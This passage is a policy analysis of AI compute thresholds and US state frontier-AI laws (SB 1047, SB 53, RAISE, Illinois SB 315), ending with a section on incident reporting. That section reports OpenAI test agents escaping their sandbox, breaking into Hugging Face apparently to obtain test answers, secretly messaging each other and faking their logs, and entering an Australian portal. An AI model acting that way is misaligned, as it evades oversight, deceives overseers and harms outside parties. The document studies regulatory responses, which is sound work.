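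That uncertainty matters for enforcement because many developers don't publish their training compute. Epoch AI rated only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. For several others, it inferred the compute from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. A model estimated at 2 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore easily have used less than 10^25. Outside researchers can check whether a forecast is roughly right, but an office needs records from a particular company or its cloud provider to prove that the company crossed a threshold.

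No equally thorough count exists for late 2026. Bertuzzi reported in April that tens of models would soon cross the European threshold, which is consistent with the forecast of 32 new ones that year but doesn't confirm it. Large developers have kept building bigger data centres since Kumar and Manning wrote, so the upper half of their range deserves at least as much attention as the median.

### How quickly a capability falls below a threshold

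Better algorithms reduce the computation that a given capability requires. Suppose a capability first needs 10^26 FLOP and the requirement falls threefold every year. After *t* years it needs 10^26/3^*t*. It reaches 10^25 when 3^*t* = 10, so

*t* = log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1 years.

The threefold rate is close to a widely cited 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues. They found that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At that rate, the compute needed falls tenfold in 2.2 years, with a range of 1.4 to 3.9 years. Their data stop in 2023, and they measured how well models predict text rather than how dangerous they are, so the rate for a particular hazard in 2026 could be quite different.

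Chips also get cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At their 2024 prices, a training run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million. If both trends hold, a developer could match the resulting model 2.1 years later with 10^25 FLOP at half the price per operation, for about $3.5 million. Many start-ups and universities could then afford to train a model that only a few large companies could afford before.

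Regulators would therefore have to lower the threshold by a factor of about three each year to keep covering the same capability, but raise it to keep their workload steady. Heim and Koessler accept that the right direction isn't obvious, since testing might also show that models of a certain size are safer than people feared, or society might develop better defences against them.

The French and German request to raise the threshold makes sense if most models just above 10^25 FLOP have proved harmless. It makes less sense as a general response to technical progress, because that progress also makes models below the threshold more capable. A government could reasonably raise the threshold for expensive duties and keep the old threshold for a short reporting duty.

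### Thresholds that follow the largest model

Kumar and Manning also considered thresholds set relative to the largest model so far. For example, a regulator could announce every three months that the law covers any new model trained with at least a tenth of the largest model's compute. They forecast that this would cover about 15 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. A cut-off of about a thirtieth would cover 21 to 22 a year, and a cut-off of about a third would cover 7.

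These numbers are stable largely because of the method. Kumar and Manning assumed that compute would keep the same distribution between large and small models, and they drew the largest model's share from the same range every year. Under those assumptions, the number of models near the largest can hardly change. Epoch AI allowed that number to vary and got a median of 11 models within a factor of ten of the largest in 2030, with 3 in its cautious scenario and 56 in its aggressive one. Kumar and Manning's own 90 per cent range for 2028 is 7 to 35. An agency could still plan for 15 models a year more safely than for a total that keeps climbing, but it should expect many more than 15 in some years.

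A single release can also move the threshold a long way. By Epoch AI's estimates, the largest model before February 2025 was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a one-tenth rule would have covered models above 5 × 10^24. Then xAI released Grok-3, trained with about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. At the next update, the threshold would have risen ninefold to 4.6 × 10^25. A new model the size of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about 3.4 × 10^25, would not have been covered, although Grok-3's release would not have made such a model any safer.

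A relative threshold stops covering a particular dangerous capability sooner than a fixed one does. Suppose the largest model's training compute grows fourfold a year, roughly the historical rate, and a dangerous capability appears in that model at 10^26 FLOP. A threshold set at one-tenth of the largest model's compute starts at 10^25 FLOP and rises fourfold a year, while the compute needed for the capability falls by a factor of three each year. The two meet when 4^*t* × 3^*t* = 10, after about 0.93 years. A developer could then build a model with that capability below the relative threshold. If the threshold were fixed at 10^25 FLOP, this would take 2.1 years.

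Kumar and Manning say that the choice between an absolute and a relative threshold depends on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to other models. A relative threshold suits unknown dangers, which will probably appear first in the most advanced models. If a capability is known to be dangerous and stays dangerous when many people have it, the law needs an absolute threshold, which does not rise with the frontier.

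### International proposals from 10^22 to 10^27

Advocates of international limits on AI disagree much more about where to set the training-compute threshold than governments do. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements, only four of which gave a threshold. *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would each require a licence for training above 10^25 FLOP and prohibit training above 10^27. Al Ramiah and colleagues would prohibit training above 10^25, while Scher and colleagues would monitor it from 10^22 and prohibit it above 10^24.

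The proposed thresholds range from 10^22 to 10^27 FLOP, a factor of 100,000, partly because they trigger different duties. Thresholds for prohibitions range from 10^24 to 10^27 and those for lighter controls from 10^22 to 10^25, a factor of 1,000 in each case. Much of the remaining disagreement is about aims. A ban at 10^27 would still allow a model trained with somewhat more compute than Grok-3, while a ban at 10^24 would rule out a new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

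A low limit on training compute leaves a safety margin for future improvements in algorithms, but it is harder to enforce. A hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, which fit in a shipping container, can perform 10^22 operations in about three days at 40 per cent of their top speed. Koopmanschap and Barten think that satellites can detect most data centres with 10,000 such chips unless someone hides them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. A low limit therefore requires better inspection, which a coarsely applied treaty may not have.

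### Triggers other than a fixed number

A legislature could use a measure other than compute, though the main alternatives fail in different ways. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that lawmakers provide for replacing the measure as well as updating the threshold.

| Trigger | Ease of measurement | Effect of time | Harm if set wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute | Developers can calculate it before training; officials need records to check | Covers more models each year, while capable models become possible below it | Too high, it misses dangerous models from any developer; too low, it overloads the office |
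| Compute relative to the largest model | Also requires the size of the largest model, which may be secret | Keeps the workload fairly stable but loses track of a known danger quickly | One bad estimate moves the threshold for everyone |
| Capability tests | Expensive, and possible only once a model exists | Keeps up with danger if experts keep updating the tests | A dangerous model may pass and appear safe |
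| Company revenue | Easy to check in audited accounts | Growth and inflation bring in more companies | Misses a well-funded laboratory with little to sell |
| Company spending on AI | Fairly easy, if accountants can separate AI from other work | Changes more slowly than compute, but cheaper training lets small spenders catch up | Exempts or covers everything a company does |

Capability tests come closest to measuring danger, but Heim and Koessler reject them as a first filter because they are costly and come late. They see similar problems with *effective compute*, which adjusts the FLOP count for better algorithms. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, a run of 10^25 FLOP in 2026 would count as 9 × 10^25 in 2024 terms. This would correct for some of the decay, but officials would have to agree on the rate of improvement, and each company would have a reason to argue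 that its methods were ordinary.

Thresholds could also be based on the number of users. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. A similar test for AI models could work for harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice, but it is less suited to biological weapons, where one malicious user may be enough to cause harm. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with user numbers to find the most widely used models.

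Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies rather than individual models, using a trigger such as a company's total spending on AI research and development. This covers a regulated company's small reasoning models and unreleased models, and avoids arguments over whether a restarted training run counts twice. It is also easier for an understaffed office to manage, because there are fewer companies than models. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. The main weakness is that the trigger could miss a small firm that builds something dangerous cheaply, which becomes more likely as algorithms improve. Companies may also keep their spending just below the threshold, as banks have done with asset thresholds.

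Company triggers seem best for duties covering an organisation's general conduct, such as security, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. They go out of date more slowly than compute thresholds, and officials can check them without much technical knowledge. They are a poor basis for deciding whether to block a particular model, because a large company releases many harmless models.

A law with two triggers can require a developer to meet both or either, and this choice affects which developers it covers. California applies its heavier duties only to developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. Suppose each trigger alone would miss 20 per cent of dangerous developers and wrongly cover 20 per cent of harmless ones, and that these errors are independent. A law requiring both triggers would then miss 36 per cent of dangerous developers and wrongly cover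 4 per cent of harmless ones, while a law requiring either would miss 4 per cent and wrongly cover 36 per cent. Real errors overlap, so the differences would be smaller. Still, requiring either trigger is better for a light duty such as reporting, and requiring both is better for a burdensome one such as a licence. An amendment that switches between the two can change a law's reach as much as a new threshold would.

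## What legislatures did to AI safety bills

Between February 2024 and July 2026, California, New York and Illinois wrote and rewrote laws for developers of the most capable AI models. Every version used a threshold of 10^26 training operations, but the duties for developers above that threshold changed a great deal. Comparing the texts shows which duties lawmakers kept after companies and governors objected.

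### California's first bill

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The original text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required a developer to decide before training whether it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon that causes mass casualties. A developer that could rule them out certified this under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most other duties. Any other developer had to secure the model, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol, and it could not train or release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. Developers did not need a license or any other official approval.

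Bargaining then made some of the bill's duties stricter. Legislators removed the exemption for models that developers had certified as safe. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists this among the proposed amendments, along with outside audits from 2028 and a power for officials to update the definition of a covered model. The bill that passed in August, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), brought the audits forward to 2026.

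The trigger became narrower. The original bill also covered any model likely to perform about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, so the trigger would have kept up with improvements in algorithms. The final version required both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $100 million paid for about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the cost condition was stricter. If the computation a dollar buys doubles in 2.1 years, $100 million would then pay for about 2.9 × 10^26 operations.

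From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but the cost condition would have stayed in the statute and risen with inflation. The agency could therefore never have extended the law to a dangerous model trained cheaply from scratch. The drafters planned for agency delay by keeping the original threshold in force until the agency adopted a new one.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later he signed Wiener's replacement for it, SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

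| Provision | SB 1047 as introduced | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs; some fine-tuned versions | Over 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety duties | Rule out hazardous capabilities before training, or take precautions; no training or release at unreasonable risk | Reasonable care, security, a shutdown capability and a written protocol; no release at unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model |
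| Audits | By outsiders "as appropriate" | Independent, every year from 2026 | None |
| Liability | Attorney general can seek damages and deletion of the model | Attorney general can seek damages, including punitive damages | No damages for breaking the safety rules |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Whistleblowers | Employees who inform the attorney general | Employees, contractors and advisers | Employees responsible for the most serious risks |
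| Maximum penalty | 10% of development cost, then 30% | 10% of computing cost, then 30%, if a violation causes harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |

SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who used enough computation to train a covered model, and to keep records for the attorney general. SB 53 also dropped this requirement. Those records could have been the second source that officials need to check a developer's own figures, as social security records were in the French study of firm sizes. Without them, California depends more on what developers declare.

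Some of SB 53's provisions are new. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and no frontier developer may make materially misleading statements about such risks. If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, that can count as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception happens outside a test and materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

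For other incidents, SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report rather than the 72 hours in SB 1047, and it also covers fewer thefts. SB 1047 would have required a report if someone stole a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) and the theft demonstrably increased the risk of serious harm. Under SB 53, developers must report a theft only if it results in death, injury, or a catastrophe as the law defines it. A state office may therefore not learn of a theft until it is too late to warn other developers or help recover the weights.

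### Did SB 53 answer the veto?

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected to judging models by cost and computation (Office of the Governor of California, *SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024). He warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law aimed only at the largest models could give people a "false sense of security". The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) also quotes his complaint that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one. Legal Dive adds that Newsom wanted any California-only law to rest on empirical evidence.

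SB 53 does little to address the objection about size. It uses the same compute threshold and also reserves its heavier duties for companies with large revenues. The legislature conceded in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk and may need another law. The bill does cover somewhat cheaper models because it drops the $100 million cost condition, and its whistleblower rules cover dangers from a frontier developer's smaller models.

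SB 53 also does not vary its duties by where a model is used. But publishing a report is a much lighter burden than a duty of reasonable care backed by damages, so there is less reason to object to requiring it for basic functions.

The request for evidence fared better. After the veto, Newsom convened the working group that produced Bommasani and colleagues' report, and according to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 is meant to implement its recommendations. The law also requires yearly summaries of incidents and yearly advice on updating its definitions. The advice must be based partly on whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this.

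The same analysis calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". Since the trigger still depends on size, removing expensive duties probably did more to win Newsom's signature than any improvement in how the law selects models. His two decisions could still be consistent if a crude measure can justify a light duty but not a heavy one, as Heim and Koessler also hold. But the veto message did not object mainly to the duties, which makes that reading harder to accept.

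### New York signs one law and replaces it

Before New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, it weakened one useful clause. The bill as introduced (New York State Senate) required a developer's safety protocol to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. The passed version, *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), required only that the protocol "enable" the developer or a third party to comply with the law.

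The passed bill still prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model if the smaller model's computing cost exceeded $5 million. This partly addressed the problem of capable models that fall below a compute threshold.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature had agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, fourteen weeks after the original, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) replaced the whole article with one based on California's SB 53. It also included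 California's introductory findings, with their reference to wildfire forecasting and the claim to be "leading the world" in AI.

| Provision | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs; some distilled models | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Safety duties | Safety protocol and safeguards; no release at unreasonable risk | Similar to SB 53, plus a filed disclosure statement | Similar to SB 53; framework required from 2028 |
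| Audits | None | None | Independent, every year from 2028 |
| Liability | Attorney general can seek penalties and court orders; no private lawsuits | Attorney general can seek penalties; no private lawsuits | Only the attorney general can enforce it |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours; 24 if there is an imminent danger to life | Within 72 hours; 24 if there is an imminent danger to life |
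| Whistleblowers | No provision | No provision | Protection and internal reporting duties |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the core transparency requirements as largely intact. The amendments kept the duties to publish but removed the ban on risky releases and the clause on distilled models. They also kept the 72-hour reporting deadline but applied it to California's narrower list of incidents, so New York's reporting rule is less strict than before even though the deadline is the same.

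Hochul's stated reason explains some of these changes, because "unreasonable risk" is vague and California's list of topics for a safety framework is more specific. But it can't explain why the maximum penalties fell by 90 per cent. For a model that cost $100 million, the original caps of $10 million and $30 million equalled SB 1047's caps of 10 and 30 per cent. The new cap for a first violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

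The amendments also made the law easier to administer. They created an office within the Department of Financial Services, made large developers pay its costs, and let it add reporting requirements. Large developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew it at least every two years. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The requirement works more like registration than licensing, because the statement mostly lists owners, addresses and contacts, and the law gives no grounds for refusing one.

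This may be a reasonable trade. Sabatier found that the support of the implementing agency mattered more than precise objectives, and an office with its own income can at least read the reports it receives. But the office can't block a dangerous model, and the attorney general has lost the express power to ask a court to stop violations of the Act.

### Illinois brings back audits

Comparing the introduced and passed versions of Illinois's SB 315 would be useless. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* records that the bill began in January 2025 as a technical change to a law on predatory lending. Legislators later used it for an AI law modelled on California's and New York's. MeriTalk reports that the bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026.

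The main addition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is an annual audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that California and New York have no equivalent. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

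This audit is weaker than the one SB 1047 would have required. An auditor under SB 1047 would have checked whether a developer had taken reasonable care and avoided releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. In Illinois, the auditor mainly checks whether the developer followed its own framework and made the required disclosures, so a company with a weak framework could pass. SB 1047 would also have given the attorney general the full report on request, while Illinois lets developers redact the copy that officials see.

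Even so, the audit clause shows that a provision can return after one legislature leaves it out. The near-unanimous vote also suggests that audits are politically possible, although companies had less reason to resist immediately because the audits start late.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three similar laws have created a national standard in practice, because developers will offer their models in all three states. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that those states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market. When states copy each other's laws, companies have less work to do, but the states also copy any mistakes. If California's definition of a reportable incident is too narrow, so are New York's and Illinois's, and the three laws then provide little of the redundancy that Capano and Woo associate with robust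 policies.

Another weakness of both the California and New York laws is that they require every frontier developer to report incidents but impose civil penalties for failing to report only on large developers. A new company with a dangerous model and $400 million in revenue would have to report incidents but would face no fine under these laws if it didn't.

### Preemption and the federal proposals

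A federal law could preempt all three state laws. New York enacted RAISE shortly after a White House order that sought to discourage state AI laws. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, the order's methods are Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. These can pressure a state, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

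The states have prepared for federal rules on incident reporting. California lets its emergency office accept compliance with a federal reporting standard at least substantially equivalent to the state's. New York does the same but requires developers to send the state copies of their federal reports, so its office would keep receiving information even if a federal agency stopped reading the reports. California also preempts local rules, but only on catastrophic risks from frontier developers, while Illinois preempts local AI regulation more generally.

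In Congress, a 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would preempt state laws for three years. If the three years started in January 2027 and the preemption covered audits, it would remove the first two years of Illinois's audit requirement. Temporary preemption is better for the states than permanent preemption, because their power to regulate would return if Congress did nothing. But some damage could outlast the three years, since state offices might lose their staff and auditors would have no work.

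A draft by Senate negotiators would instead impose a duty of care and create a power to block models. These resemble the provisions the states gave up first. If federal bargaining follows the same pattern, the final text will keep the reporting duties and lose the power to block. A federal law that weakened those duties and preempted the states would leave less regulation than exists now, so the two parts need to be judged together.

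Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Their bill, which has not become law, would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. Reason magazine argued in November 2026 that this would criminalise existing AI. The objection resembles the one to Nevada's early definition of driverless cars. A ban needs a more precise definition than a reporting duty because an error in the definition can make a harmless product illegal. In November Casar prioritised a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. This would reduce the problem if drafters could distinguish such systems from ordinary programming tools.

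### What the European Union postponed

The EU's AI Act was already in force when pressure to loosen it grew. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest. The duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, would move from August 2027 to August 2028 at the latest. The Commission also proposed softening a requirement that companies make sure their staff understand AI.

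The Commission could not make these changes alone. The dates were in the Act itself, so changing them required an amending law agreed by the European Parliament and the member states. A delegated act could have changed the 10^25 FLOP threshold more easily, yet the dates were changed first. A difficult procedure evidently matters less when most of the people who have to agree to a change want it.

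The Commission's main explanation was that technical standards for high-risk systems were late. Companies were supposed to use those standards to show compliance, so the delay held up many duties, just as one missing clearance could hold up a project in Oakland.

The proposal kept the basic duties for developers of general-purpose models, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on schedule in August 2026. Those duties apply to far fewer companies, and developers could already use a voluntary code of practice to comply. The decision to keep the duties is therefore weak evidence that European governments consider frontier risks more important than unfair hiring software.

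### Which provisions survive bargaining

In the American states, the duty to publish safety practices survived most consistently. The passed version of SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act both included it, as do all three final laws. Both earlier bills also banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but none of the final laws does. One likely reason is that reporting costs companies much less than such a ban.

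Another reason is that the major developers had already begun publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, according to SB 53's findings. The largest companies therefore had little to gain by fighting a requirement to continue. Making the practice compulsory can still help, because it reaches developers that had published little and makes it harder for the others to stop.

But a large developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law sets no minimum level of safety for the framework. It mainly prevents companies from abandoning their commitments quietly, which is useful only if somebody reads the changes and can make the company regret them.

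CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers, is the clearest case of a provision that survived because nobody minded it. It appears in both versions of SB 1047 and in SB 53. Under SB 53, even planning for the cluster starts only if the legislature provides money, so legislators could support the idea without paying for it. We therefore can't infer from its survival in the three texts whether it would work.

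John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. That is a good argument for passing reporting requirements first, but a weaker one for stopping there, because a report can reveal a danger without giving anyone the power to act on it.

A provision's survival is better evidence of its value when it had determined opponents and its supporters gave up something else to keep it. New York's dedicated office may be an example, since developers have to pay for it. The texts alone can't confirm this, because they don't record what each side offered in private.

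### The trouble with studying only enacted laws

Researchers can observe a bill's effects only if it becomes law. Suppose legislators introduce 100 AI bills, half with release bans and half with only reporting duties. If 2 per cent of the release-ban bills and 20 per cent of the reporting bills pass, the result is one law with a release ban and ten with only reporting duties. A review of these laws would find that 91 per cent require only reporting, and would have almost no evidence about release bans, even if bans prevented far more harm.

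A drafter who expects a veto leaves out the clauses most likely to provoke it before the bill is introduced, so nobody records them as defeated. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* lists SB 53's sponsors as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. These groups were working after SB 1047 had failed, so their requests in 2025 may reflect what they thought Newsom would sign more than what they thought would work best.

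Counting each state as a separate success would also exaggerate the evidence. New York copied California, and Illinois copied both, so the three laws are closer to one experiment than to three. Researchers also can't use one state as a control for another, because the same few companies sell the same models in all three. If Illinois's audits make a developer more careful, the developer's customers in California will benefit too.

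A better study would include failed bills and follow individual clauses through every draft, recording who opposed each one and what replaced it. To measure effects, researchers could compare what the same developer did before and after a duty began. The staggered start dates help a little. Illinois's audits will start two years after California's reporting duties did, so changes in between can't result from the audits themselves, though they could result from companies preparing early.

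## AI reporting and safety laws in operation

Executive Order 14110 was the first American rule that made frontier AI developers report to the government. President Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is harder to repeal than an executive order, but it did not make OpenAI report the best-known AI incident of the law's first year.

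### The 2023 executive order

A president needs authority from Congress to impose duties on companies. Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that lets the government direct industry for national defence and collect information from companies. Under the order, a company had to report if it was training, or planned to train, a model above a compute threshold, set at 10^26 operations for most models. It had to describe the training, say who held the model's weights and how it protected them, and share the results of *red-team* tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and total power.

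The Commerce Department began collecting this information in early 2024. In September it proposed a regulation to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized it when Trump revoked the order. Epoch AI estimates that no company had released a model trained with more than 10^26 operations by then, so the duty mainly affected training runs that companies had planned or started. The government did not publish the reports, and outsiders can't tell how useful they were.

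Critics objected to using a wartime production law to regulate software, and the Republican Party had promised in its 2024 platform to repeal the order. Because the order might be repealed, companies had little reason to build a costly reporting system.

Some of the order's other results outlived it. The Commerce Department had set up an AI Safety Institute to do much of the testing. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept its voluntary testing agreements with developers. Federal agencies kept their chief AI officers and their public lists of AI uses, partly because Congress had separately required the lists and partly because the new administration wanted agencies to use AI. State legislators copied the order's figure of 10^26 into their own laws. But no separate statute required companies to report, and the reporting duty did not serve the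 new administration's aims. Nobody lost income when the reports stopped, so the duty also lacked the kind of defender that Patashnik thinks a lasting policy needs.

### Why California did not require a report on the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. Agents (models that carry out long tasks without supervision) left the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for download. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had been responsible.

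SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident. According to Mission Local, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold".

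| Kind of incident | Wording in the statute | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with a model | "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", if it "results in death or bodily injury" | No known deaths or injuries |
| Catastrophe | "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | No known damage on the required scale |
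| Loss of control | "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | Loss of control, but no known deaths or injuries |
| Deception | "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", if this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Debatable |

The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of several listed things, including carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading its developer's control. OpenAI's agents did both. The drafters therefore foresaw this behaviour, but they mostly required a report only after it had hurt someone or done enormous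 damage.

The fourth kind of incident, unlike the others, requires no injury. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. The law excludes safety evaluations only if they are designed to provoke deception. OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking, and nobody had told the agents to leave the test environment or hide what they were doing. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion too broadly when it uses it to explain the lack of a report.

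OpenAI had a better argument on the last condition, because it is debatable whether the episode showed a materially increased risk of mass death or billion-dollar damage. Agents that escape, coordinate and attack an outside company without being asked are arguably good evidence of that risk, and a careful official could have decided either way. But the developer decides first, and it has an obvious reason to conclude that it doesn't have to report.

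The same law defines incidents more broadly in its whistleblower provisions. According to the text on FindLaw, an incident involving stolen weights also counts there if it damages property, and the definition applies to all foundation models rather than only those above the compute threshold. This definition would not clearly have covered the break-in either, but it shows that the drafters chose to require injury for reporting. It also shows that an employee may be responsible for managing incidents that the company never has to report.

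The emergency office applied the text much as the legislature wrote it, so this was not coarse implementation. If the test is whether a drafter could have foreseen the problem, most of the fault lies in the law. Even with a report filed under the existing deadline, the state might not have learned of the attack much sooner. If OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing on 21 July, it would have had until 5 August to file, two weeks after its public announcement. A broader definition would have been more useful in May, when OpenAI detected irregular activity.

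### The argument over a broader definition

Senator Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was strong. In September he told Mission Local that the break-in would have been reportable under SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed. Wiener was running for Congress and defending his own bill, but the bill's text supports his claim. SB 1047 would have required a report if a model autonomously did something no user had requested and this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could still have disputed that the break-in increased that risk, but it could not have used the absence of injuries as a reason not to report.

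Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode and another supporter of SB 1047, goes further. He thinks the bill's mandatory audits and its duty to take precautions could have helped prevent such incidents. That is possible, but the audits would not have begun until 2026, and an auditor could easily have missed an unknown flaw in OpenAI's test environment. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had opposed the bill, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing it. Khanna wants a federal institute to regulate AI.

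The emergency office defends the narrow definition, telling Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make AI companies report all their security problems to the state. It is right that a vague definition backed by heavy penalties can bury important reports under minor ones, but a duty to report only models that attack outside systems or evade their developer's control would not. The governor's office counts "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. Even 100 reports a year would be about two a week, which a small staff can read.

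Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* makes a more general case for disclosure and incident reporting over technical requirements or approval before release, because legislators can then write rules for demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. But legislators can't learn from incidents they don't hear about, including those that cause little harm. The argument therefore supports keeping SB 53's duties light but gives little support for keeping its definition of an incident narrow.

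OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to amend the law "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for behavior such as breaking into computer systems, and to meet stricter cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes a technology executive who points out that smaller competitors may not be able to absorb the cost. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

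The request may be partly self-interested and still be right. A company can't report an attack it hasn't noticed, whatever the reporting deadline, and Hugging Face noticed this one first. Monitoring would correct that weakness, but the state would benefit only if developers also had to tell it what their monitoring found. Calls from a leading company for a stricter law also make it harder for legislators to say that the industry couldn't cope with one.

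### How governments and the public learned of other incidents

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal that publishes Medicare statistics. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said no personal information had been accessed. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach after a phone call with Sam Altman and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to disclose it. The trade publication Information Age reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September.

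SB 53 would not have required a report of this breach either, because it hurt nobody. Even a broader California law would have sent the report to an office in Sacramento with no duty to pass it to Canberra. A reporting law for models that act over the internet should therefore require the developer to tell the victim as well as the regulator. Legislators and company lawyers already know this idea from data breach laws, which have long required companies to notify the people affected.

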